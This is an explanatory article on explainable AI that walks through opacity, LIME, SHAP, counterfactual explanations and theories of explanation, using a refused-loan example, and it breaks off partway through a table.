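# Explainable AI and the black-box problem: what post hoc explanations can do, where they fail and how they mislead

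## What is the black-box problem, and what should explainable AI do about it?

The black-box problem arises when the people concerned cannot follow how an AI system produced its output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make such outputs understandable to people. For example, suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. She earns 3,400 euros a month, is still paying off a car and has run her credit card close to its limit. The bank enters these facts, and perhaps a few hundred others, into a model, which returns a score of 0.61. The bank lends only at 0.70 or above, so it turns her down.

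Each item of information that goes into the model is a feature. The model is a mathematical function f that takes her list of features x and returns a number f(x), here an estimate of the probability that she will repay. The bank chooses the threshold of 0.70, which is not part of the function. A bank that wanted more business could set it at 0.60, and she would get the loan with the same score.

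Engineers trained the function on records of past borrowers, including who repaid, rather than writing it by hand. The training procedure adjusted the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores fitted those records. A simple model has a few dozen weights and a large neural network has billions. The applicant may know the model's inputs, and she does know its output. If she cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other, it is a black box to her, or, more formally, opaque.

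### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity that even a system's designers cannot understand. Each needs a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A bank may keep its scoring formula secret so that competitors cannot copy it and applicants cannot game it. The formula need not be complicated. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the features, and cites interpretability as a reason. An applicant who cannot see the weights still faces a black box, although the company's own analysts do not. A court or regulator could end this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure.

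Disclosure would not help everyone, because most people cannot read a model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) notes that publishing an algorithm's code would not explain it in terms most users could understand. An applicant who cannot read the model needs to be taught how, or needs an expert to read it for them.

Even an expert with full access to a model may be unable to say how it produced a score, because the model is too complex. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, points out that anyone can inspect a neural network's layers, nodes and weights, but that even its programmers could not make sense of them. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* explains that training sets the weights automatically, and that there are too many for anyone to monitor the process or easily inspect the result. *Ethics of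 Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "standard opacity" for cases where the outcome is opaque even to expert programmers. Most explainable AI tries to deal with complexity. It does little about secrecy, since a bank that hides its model can also choose which explanations to release.

### Is some opacity permanent?

Philosophers have asked whether this kind of complexity could ever go away. Much of their discussion uses definitions from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), which is about simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every element of the process that is relevant to knowledge. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Both definitions are relative to a person.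 A small credit model can be opaque to an applicant until an analyst takes her through it. If the model were essentially opaque to her, no explanation could teach her every relevant element.

Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. How far this applies to a credit model depends on which elements of the process count as relevant, which he allowed to vary with the kind of process. If every multiplication counts, humans will never be able to understand a large network. But people reasonably rely on pocket calculators without knowing every step inside them.

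Beisbart (2026) takes a middle position in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* He argues that Humphreys's notion of opacity applies to some forms of machine learning and explains part of why scientists call models opaque, such as their difficulty predicting what a model will do. Another cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem: someone who tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape and no idea where in it to find turbulence or temperature. Physicists do have these higher-level concepts for water. If neural networks are opaque partly because researchers lack such concepts for them, research could make them less opaque even though no one will ever check all the arithmetic.

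### From expert systems to DARPA

People wanted computer programs to explain themselves long before machine learning became successful. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases and their treatment. It was an expert system, which means its knowledge consisted of if-then rules written by people. When the program asked for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Each further WHY moved one step up the chain of reasoning, until it reached the topmost goal. A HOW command showed how the program had reached a conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that such features have a practical purpose, because both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

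MYCIN gave process-level explanations, which list the steps that actually produced its advice. Every system of that era could produce such a trace, but an accurate trace was not enough. When researchers reused MYCIN's explanation facility in a teaching program, they were surprised by how little it helped students, who could see which rule came next without learning why a doctor would proceed in that order. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes how a successor, NEOMYCIN, addressed this by adding explicit problem-solving strategies, with rules for tasks such as building a hypothesis and pursuing it. Research on these systems also helped clarify a distinction that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) draws between explaining how a system works in a way that makes sense to its users and justifying its design to another AI researcher.

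Later systems built with machine learning lacked this readable trace. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016 and launched it in May 2017, bringing the field's name into common use. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its target as the end user who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's many alarms to pursue. The programme aimed to help these users understand the system and "appropriately trust" it, which includes knowing when not to trust it.

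The programme had three strategies. Some teams would modify neural networks to learn more explainable features. Others would train models with an interpretable structure. The rest would use what DARPA called model induction, which means treating any model as a black box and experimenting with its inputs and outputs to infer an approximate model that people can understand. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that the programme brought post hoc explanation into the mainstream while interpretable models became an afterthought. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation in the same year, 2016, which gave companies a legal reason to be interested in explainability too.

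DARPA also decided how to judge success. Its teams were to run experiments in which people did a task with and without explanations, and to measure the users' satisfaction, mental model of the system, performance and trust. A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another, since a user may be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the system.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

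Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust in AI. Lipton had earlier questioned this kind of view, noting that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

Lipton argues that people want explanations when measured accuracy leaves out something they care about. He cites a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, which was correct in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that had lowered their risk. The pattern would have improved the model's accuracy on past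 patients, but someone who saw how the model used asthma would have noticed the problem.

Besides a model's accuracy, different people need to know different things about it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists the usual groups. Developers want to find faults and improve the model. Professional users, such as doctors and loan officers, want to judge when to rely on it. Decision subjects, the people affected by a decision, want to contest it or get a different one next time. Regulators and auditors want to check that the system complies with the law and with ethical and business standards. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formal documentation regulators and auditors ask for may conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

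We can try one explanation of the refused loan on each of them. Suppose the bank reports that the applicant's heavy use of her credit card limit lowered her score more than any other feature.

- The developer learns that the model behaved as expected in one case. To find a fault she would need many cases, above all the ones where the model went wrong.
- The loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the score. For that he needs to know how often the model errs about people like this applicant, and the report is silent on it.
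- The applicant can check whether the bank has her card balance right. She also has a hint about what to change, though not by how much.
- The regulator wants to know whether the model treats comparable groups of applicants alike, and one refusal cannot show that.

The aims can also conflict. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This does not change their ability to repay, so an explanation that helps applicants raise their scores may make those scores less reliable for the bank. If enough borrowers act on such advice, the developers will have to rebuild the model.

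In practice, explanations have served developers best. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations, not all of which used explanation methods. Among those that did, the most common readers were machine-learning engineers, who used the explanations to check models before release. One lender gave explanations to its loan officers. In a healthcare case concerning access to Medicare, engineers received explanations of what would have had to be different for another result, although this is information a patient might want.

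Interviewees also gave reasons why so few explanations reached the public. Explanations often disagreed with the judgement of subject experts, some took too long to compute, and some might have allowed outsiders to reconstruct private data from the model. The sample was small and drawn largely from members of one body, the Partnership on AI, and the interviews took place before chatbots were in general use, so the proportions may well have shifted. But *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions need to know, still holds that current explanations rarely meet their needs, and Afroogh and colleagues find that the field has not agreed on whom explainable AI is for.

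### The basic terms

Writers on explainable AI use its terms loosely, and many treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. The table below lists common distinctions. The decision tree in the first row comes from Robbins, who calls it simple and "clearly problematic" as a way to make lending decisions.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable model | A model simple enough in form for a person to follow its own calculation | Approve anyone earning over 5,000 euros a month; approve anyone earning over 3,000 who has no debt; refuse the rest. She earns 3,400 and has debts, so the answer is no. |
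| Post hoc explanation | An account of an output, produced after the fact, that does not make the model itself understandable | A second program probes the scoring model and reports that her card debt counted most against her. |
| Local explanation | An explanation of one decision | Why she scored 0.61 |
| Global explanation | An explanation of the model's behaviour as a whole | How scores rise with income across all applicants |
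| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually did | Low, if the bank blames her card debt and the score really turned on her postcode |
| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation seems to its reader | High for card debt, whether or not the model made any use of it |

Whether a model is interpretable depends on its size as much as on its type. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The small tree above passes easily, but one with thousands of branches fails and may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readable weights can also be misleading. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

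Post hoc explanations avoid the limit on size, because the bank can keep whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, which give each feature a number for its share in the output, and counterfactual explanations, like those in the Medicare case. Nearly all explanations people see in practice are local, and nobody Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying a global method.

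A post hoc explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions in a game and a second model learned to put the strategy into words. Researchers trained the second model to match explanations that human players had given, so its explanations could sound like a player's reasons and still be wrong about why the first model acted as it did.

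Afroogh and colleagues go further and make doubt about faithfulness part of their definition of explainable AI. If a second model matched the first completely, they argue, the first would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That seems right for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is too strong for a partial one. The bank can run its model again with the applicant's card balance set to zero and everything else unchanged. If the score comes back as 0.72, it is true that a cleared card would have got her the loan under that model, even if nobody understands the rest of it.

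## How are post hoc explanations made?

Many standard post hoc methods repeatedly change a model's input, run the model again and record what happens to the output. A bank does this on a small scale when it reruns its model with an applicant's card balance set to zero. The methods differ in which changes they make and in how they reduce the results to something a person can read.

A real credit model has too many features to check by hand, so this example uses a smaller one. Lender A considers only whether an applicant's income is low and whether her savings are low, and it approves anyone who scores at least 0.6. It has refused an applicant with low income and low savings, and it compares her with a reference applicant who has neither.

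| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not low (reference applicant) | Not low | 0.8 | Approved |
| Low | Not low | 0.5 | Refused |
| Not low | Low | 0.5 | Refused |
| Low (refused applicant) | Low | 0.2 | Refused |

Nobody needs an explanation method for a model that fits in four rows, but it makes the methods' answers easy to check.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is "model-agnostic" in that it works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. Its premise is that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a simple weighted sum near a particular input. LIME finds that sum in five steps.

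1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
2. Make several thousand variants of the input by switching off random parts. A switched-off word disappears from the text, and a switched-off patch turns grey.
3. Run the original model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original input.
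5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most K parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is a variant, z′ is the same variant written as a list of ones and zeros for parts on and off, and f(z) is the original model's output. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, and in practice it rules out any g with more than K parts. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original input x. The number σ, the kernel width, sets how far the neighbourhood reaches.

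For Lender A, switching a fact off means replacing it with the reference applicant's value. This gives only four variants, and the sum 0.8 − 0.3 × (low income) − 0.3 × (low savings) matches all four scores exactly, so each fact gets a weight of −0.3. If the user had set K to 1, the explanation would have omitted one of two equally important facts.

The weights make no difference here because the fit is exact, but they matter with most models. Suppose another lender's score is flat at 0.2 for savings up to 5,000 euros, climbs to 0.5 at 6,000 and stays flat from there. For an applicant with 3,000 euros, a small σ keeps the fit on the first flat stretch, so savings get a coefficient near zero. A larger σ includes the climb, so savings appear to help. Both answers are reasonable for their own range, but an applicant who receives only one cannot tell which range it covers. Mittelstadt, Russell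 and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a three-way trade-off between an approximation's simplicity, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy there.

The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". Switching patches of a photo on and off can't explain this label, because the sepia tone is a property of the whole picture.

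Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose workings they already knew. They trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews to use at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is encouraging, although LIME is least needed for models this simple.

### The husky and the wolf

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. In the 20 training pictures they chose, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

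They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had most influenced each prediction.

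Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

People trusted the bad model much less after seeing the explanations, as they should have. But the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photos again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The students also knew from their courses that models can pick up accidental patterns, and snow is easy to recognise once a picture highlights it. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can help trained people find a conspicuous fault, but weaker evidence that it can help them find subtle faults or help readers like the loan applicant.

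Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without that training. They built two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. The first got 94.0% right on held-out posts from its own newsgroup data but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on accidental features of the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. The researchers removed many such words by hand for the second, which got 88.6% right on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on new pages. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side were good at picking the better one. A cruder method, which deletes the most influential words one at a time, also helped them, though less than LIME did.

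### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb, so its coefficients need not add up to the model's output. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score.

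The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. The number of features is d, and |S| is the number in S. The value v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in that score when i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are added one at a time in random order.

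Lender A has two features, so the only sets that leave out income are the empty set and the set containing savings. Each has a weight of 1/2. Adding low income to the empty set lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, and adding it to the set containing low savings lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2.

φ(income) = ½ × (0.5 − 0.8) + ½ × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.3

The same calculation gives savings a contribution of −0.3. Adding both contributions to the reference score gives the applicant's score, 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2.

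Lundberg and Lee prove that, of all the additive ways to divide up the score, only this one has all three of the following properties. The shares must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share must not fall (consistency).

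The theorem does not specify v. Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so the user has to choose what to fill in. Lender A uses the values of a reference applicant with no problems. A different reference can change the shares even though the model stays the same. If Lender A had picked an applicant with a good income but low savings, the starting score would be 0.5, income would still get −0.3, and savings would get 0, because the two applicants would not differ on savings. With a group of reference applicants, half of them with low savings, savings would get −0.15.

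People who use Shapley values to explain a model have to choose how to represent an absent feature. One option is to replace it with its value in a baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model in which, if the baseline is the average person, someone of average height and weight gets an attribution of zero for both. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single baseline only when there is an informative reference value to compare with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value that represent absent features differently.

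Correlated features raise a further problem, because two versions of SHAP can explain the same score differently. Marginal SHAP fills in unknown features with values from past records, whether or not those records match the applicant on the known features. Conditional SHAP uses only records that match. Suppose a model scores people with low incomes 0.2 and everyone else 0.8, without using savings. Suppose also that half of past applicants had low incomes, and that these were exactly the people with low savings. For our applicant, who has low income and low savings, marginal SHAP gives income −0.3 and savings 0. Conditional SHAP gives each −0.15, even though the model never uses savings, because her low savings imply that her income is low.

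Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version in almost all cases because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management, objecting that the marginal one runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, which here would include low earners with ample savings. For an applicant who wants to know how the lender's formula used her details, the marginal version seems the better choice, since it cannot attribute the decision to a feature that the formula ignores.

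Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since two features make four possible sets but thirty make more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, much as LIME does, with weights derived from the Shapley formula. A later variant, TreeSHAP, computes exact values efficiently for models made of decision trees.

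### Counterfactual search

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a different kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It presents a similar input that would have produced a different output, instead of dividing up a score.

To find one, Wachter and colleagues solve

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is a candidate alternative, y′ is the score she would need, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises a candidate for missing the target score, and the second for being far from her actual data. λ sets the balance between the two. In practice, the search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and tries again until the score is close enough to y′. Unlike training, the search changes the input and keeps the model's weights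 fixed. Running it from several random starting points reduces the risk of a poor solution and can also produce several different counterfactuals.

Lender A has so few possible inputs that a search can try them all. Raising only the applicant's income or only her savings would bring her score to 0.5, short of the 0.6 needed for approval. Raising both would bring it to 0.8, so the counterfactual that secures approval changes both. She could not have worked this out from the two SHAP values alone, because they divide up the score but don't include the lender's threshold.

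At a threshold of 0.5, either change alone would have been enough, and the distance measure would have determined which one she heard about. Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted below-average grades for one student, who had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and the researchers searched for the nearest input that would make the prediction average.

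With ordinary squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Exam scores vary over a much wider range than grade averages do, so an absurd rise in the grade average, from 2.7 to 8.4, counted as a small step. Wachter and colleagues then divided the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and added up the results. With this new distance, the student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. The new distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

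The search can also return values that no real person could have. For this student it first returned a race of −1.0, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. A lender would also have to decide which features the search may change, since it would be little use to tell an applicant that she would have needed to be younger.

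Even a change that a person can make may take time. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she needs two years to save the money, she will be 34 when she reapplies, but the original counterfactual kept her age at 32.

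### Saliency maps, anchors and surrogates

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance. The simplest version measures importance by the gradient, which is how much the output would change for a tiny change in that pixel. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, but it requires access to the network's internals. The gradient can also be near zero for pixels that made a large difference, if the output has levelled off.

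Several methods refine this approach. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. The choice of baseline matters, as it does in SHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that black is often the default for images. With a black baseline, the formula gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the network relied on it. Grad-CAM, described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), uses gradients from the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing that still preserves information about where things are in the image. It produces a coarse heat map of regions.

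An anchor is a rule that is enough, at least most of the time, to determine the output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines anchors by two numbers. Coverage is the share of all cases that fit the rule, and precision is the share of those cases that get the same output as the one being explained. For Lender A, "income is low" is an anchor with a precision of 1, because everyone with a low income is refused. "Savings are low" is another. Either fact alone is enough to explain the refusal, but the applicant would have to change both to be approved. Users have to decide how much precision to give up for a rule that covers more people.

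A global surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the complex one across all inputs, an example of what DARPA called model induction. The user collects the original model's outputs for many cases and fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to them. A tree for Lender A could refuse anyone with a low income, then anyone with low savings, and approve the rest. It would match every decision, though not the scores. A tree with only one test would get some decisions wrong. If it tested only income, for example, it would approve people with good incomes and low savings, whom Lender A refuses. For a realistic model, the user has to choose between a larger tree that is hard to read and a smaller one that makes more mistakes.

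### Which methods people use

In 2025 and 2026, the choice of method has depended largely on the kind of data. For tables of features, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call Shapley values the de facto standard. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Among firms that used AI, 81% used some explainability method, 72% used feature importance (a general ranking of a model's features), and 64% used SHAP. More than half used three or more methods. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which usually combines many decision trees, so TreeSHAP's speed probably helps explain SHAP's popularity.

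Grad-CAM is more common than SHAP or LIME for medical images. A 2023 review cited in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) counted nine uses of Grad-CAM and its close relatives in brain imaging, and two each of SHAP and LIME. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which covers more kinds of data, found SHAP in 17 studies and Grad-CAM in seven. Researchers also combine the methods, as in *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026), which applies all three to the same malaria-detection model.

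*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. The sample is too small to rank the methods reliably by use.

Financial supervisors now name some of these methods. *Managing explanations* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as post hoc techniques and summarises guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors. Under that guidance, insurers could require complex models to be used with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limitations. Counterfactuals do not lead any of the counts above, but the paper suggests they may suit ordinary consumers better than a technical account.

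## Do people need an everyday or a scientific explanation?

Philosophers of science and psychologists have different ideas of a good explanation. A scientific explanation connects an event to general relations that also hold in other cases, or gives as complete an account of its causes as possible. An everyday explanation tells a particular person why one thing happened rather than another. Someone whose loan application was refused could ask for either.

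### Laws and interventions

The best-known theory of scientific explanation, the covering-law model, dates from 1948. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, recount that earlier thinkers such as Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem wanted to judge physical theories by how well they described the world rather than by whether they explained it. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim then made explanation a central topic in the philosophy of science. On their model, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular facts of the case.

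The refused loan easily fits this pattern. The bank refuses everyone who scores below 0.70, the applicant scored 0.61, and so the bank refused her. The deduction is valid but tells her next to nothing. She could ask the bank to deduce the score as well, which it could do by writing out the function f with all its weights and applying it to her data. The function plays the same part in this argument as a law of nature, though it isn't one. For a large network, the deduction would be complete, but nobody could read it.

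Philosophers soon found counterexamples to Hempel's model of explanation, and Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, notes that they have not agreed on a replacement. In one standard counterexample, the height of a flagpole can be deduced from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Afroogh and colleagues nevertheless recommend Hempel's model to explainable AI for scientific problems and describe it as a search for causal relationships, even though a deduction like this one can fit the model without running from cause to effect.

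James Woodward's theory instead defines causes by experiment. According to the summary in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022), X is a cause of Y if changing X, and nothing else that affects Y independently, changes Y across a variety of circumstances. Such a change to X is called an intervention. For example, setting the applicant's card balance to zero raises her score to 0.72, so her balance was a cause of her score. To establish a general relation, the bank would have to repeat the experiment on other applicants and find out where the effect stops.

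Intervening on a model is easy because the bank can change one input and hold the others fixed. In real life, the applicant might have to use her savings to pay off her credit card, which would change another input.

### How people explain things to one another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, because Miller thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He starts from David Lewis's idea that to explain an event is to give someone information about its causal history, though not necessarily all of it. Most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops, even though the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang.

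Miller's first finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and he calls the alternative the foil. He describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of people who watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened if they hadn't. The participants' eyes followed the path one ball would have taken without the collision.

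The right answer depends on the applicant's foil, meaning what she is comparing the refusal with. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, it can cite her card balance, since clearing it would have got her the loan. If she asks why a colleague on the same salary got a loan, the answer must cite a difference between them, perhaps her car loan. If she asks why another bank approved her on the same data, the answer is a difference between the banks' models or thresholds. Räz points out that researchers have concentrated on contrasts between inputs and should also consider contrasts between models and between sets of training data.

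Räz does not think every explanation needs a foil, though. If the model is a short weighted sum, the bank can answer "why did I get this score?" by showing her the sum, and she can work out the contrasts herself.

Everyday explanations are also selective. The bank's model has hundreds of features, but a loan officer would mention only one or two. People leave out causes that the listener already takes for granted or that have no bearing on the question, and they look for something abnormal. A card close to its limit stands out more than an ordinary salary. Miller warns that cognitive biases affect this choice, so the cause that stands out may not be the one with the largest effect.

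People also find causes more satisfying than statistics. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that borrowers close to their card limit default twice as often as others. She may well ask why. If the loan officer adds that such borrowers often have no reserve for an unexpected bill, the statistic makes more sense. But the officer has to supply that explanation, because the model learned only the association.

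Finally, explanations are social. People give them in conversation and adapt them to what the listener seems to believe. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. Its user asks why it chose spider instead of beetle, then how it arrived at eight legs, then how it knows that spiders have eight, and then why the animal couldn't be an octopus. Each question follows from the previous answer. Our applicant might object that she pays off her card in full every month, and a loan officer could reply that the bank records the balance just before she pays. She couldn't get that reply from a printed chart of SHAP values.

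Most of this research is about people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to AI partly because de Graaf and Malle argue that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so will want the same kind of explanation from them. Their argument is more plausible for a chatbot than for a credit score. But a credit applicant is dealing with a bank as well as a model, and can reasonably expect the bank's staff to answer a follow-up question.

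### Simplified models offered as explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues use Miller's review to argue that explainable AI mostly does not produce everyday explanations. People who call for explanations usually ask about a particular decision or model, so they are asking for an everyday explanation. Most methods instead fit a simple model to the complex one. The result is more like the approximate models that scientists use to predict how a physical system will behave under certain conditions.

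Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Newtonian physics, which is good enough for much day-to-day engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. GPS satellites, for instance, would not be accurate enough without corrections from general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's equations safely because they know these limits. As the statistician George Box put it, "all models are wrong but some are useful". Mittelstadt and colleagues object that explainable AI calls its approximations "explanations", which suggests reliable knowledge of how the complex model works.

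To show what a user of such an approximation needs to know, they borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A model has positive analogies, which are properties known to match the thing it represents, and negative analogies, which are known not to match. It also has neutral analogies, where nobody knows yet. Suppose LIME fits a weighted sum to the bank's model near our applicant, and in this sum every extra 1,000 euros of card debt lowers the score by 0.02. A developer might sort its properties like this:

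- **Positive:** close to her present balance, the bank's score really does fall by about 0.02 per 1,000 euros.
- **Negative:** the sum is a straight line, so a large enough income would give a score above 1. The bank's score is a probability and can't exceed 1.
- **Neutral:** the same 0.02 may or may not apply to someone with twice her income. Nobody has tested it.

An applicant who receives only the figure 0.02 cannot do this sorting. She might reasonably assume that the figure applies to any balance and any borrower.

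A linear model has to give each feature a single weight, and for some relationships no single weight is correct. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt an example from Miller, in which someone takes a creature for a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they hear that it has three wings, they will probably still think it is a bee that has lost one. If they hear that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. The importance of wings therefore depends on how many are missing. They would accept that it was a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so the importance of legs also depends on the number of wings.

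Experts can manage these limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare an approximate model to a do-it-yourself kit that lets a trained user answer "what if" questions and find out how the system might break. Within its proper range, the model can be more informative than an explanation of one decision. But they argue that it is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to someone who doesn't know that range. They want researchers to develop contrastive methods that people can question and argue with. They also want anyone who shows an approximate model to a person affected by a decision to state the model's limits.

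Two of the methods they favour, including one they had proposed themselves, search for counterfactuals. The advantage of a counterfactual is that the bank can run the model on the alternative input and get an exact answer. They acknowledge that a single alternative may still be irrelevant to what the person wants to know. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, adds that a counterfactual method must select a few cases from many, so it also simplifies the model.

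### What a short explanation leaves out

An explanation is easier to understand if it gives only a few causes, chosen to suit the listener, but it then leaves out most of what determined the output. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate how much is left out. Suppose the bank compares our applicant with a reference applicant who has no card debt, and each feature simply adds to or subtracts from the score.

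| Item | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Reference applicant's score | 0.89 |
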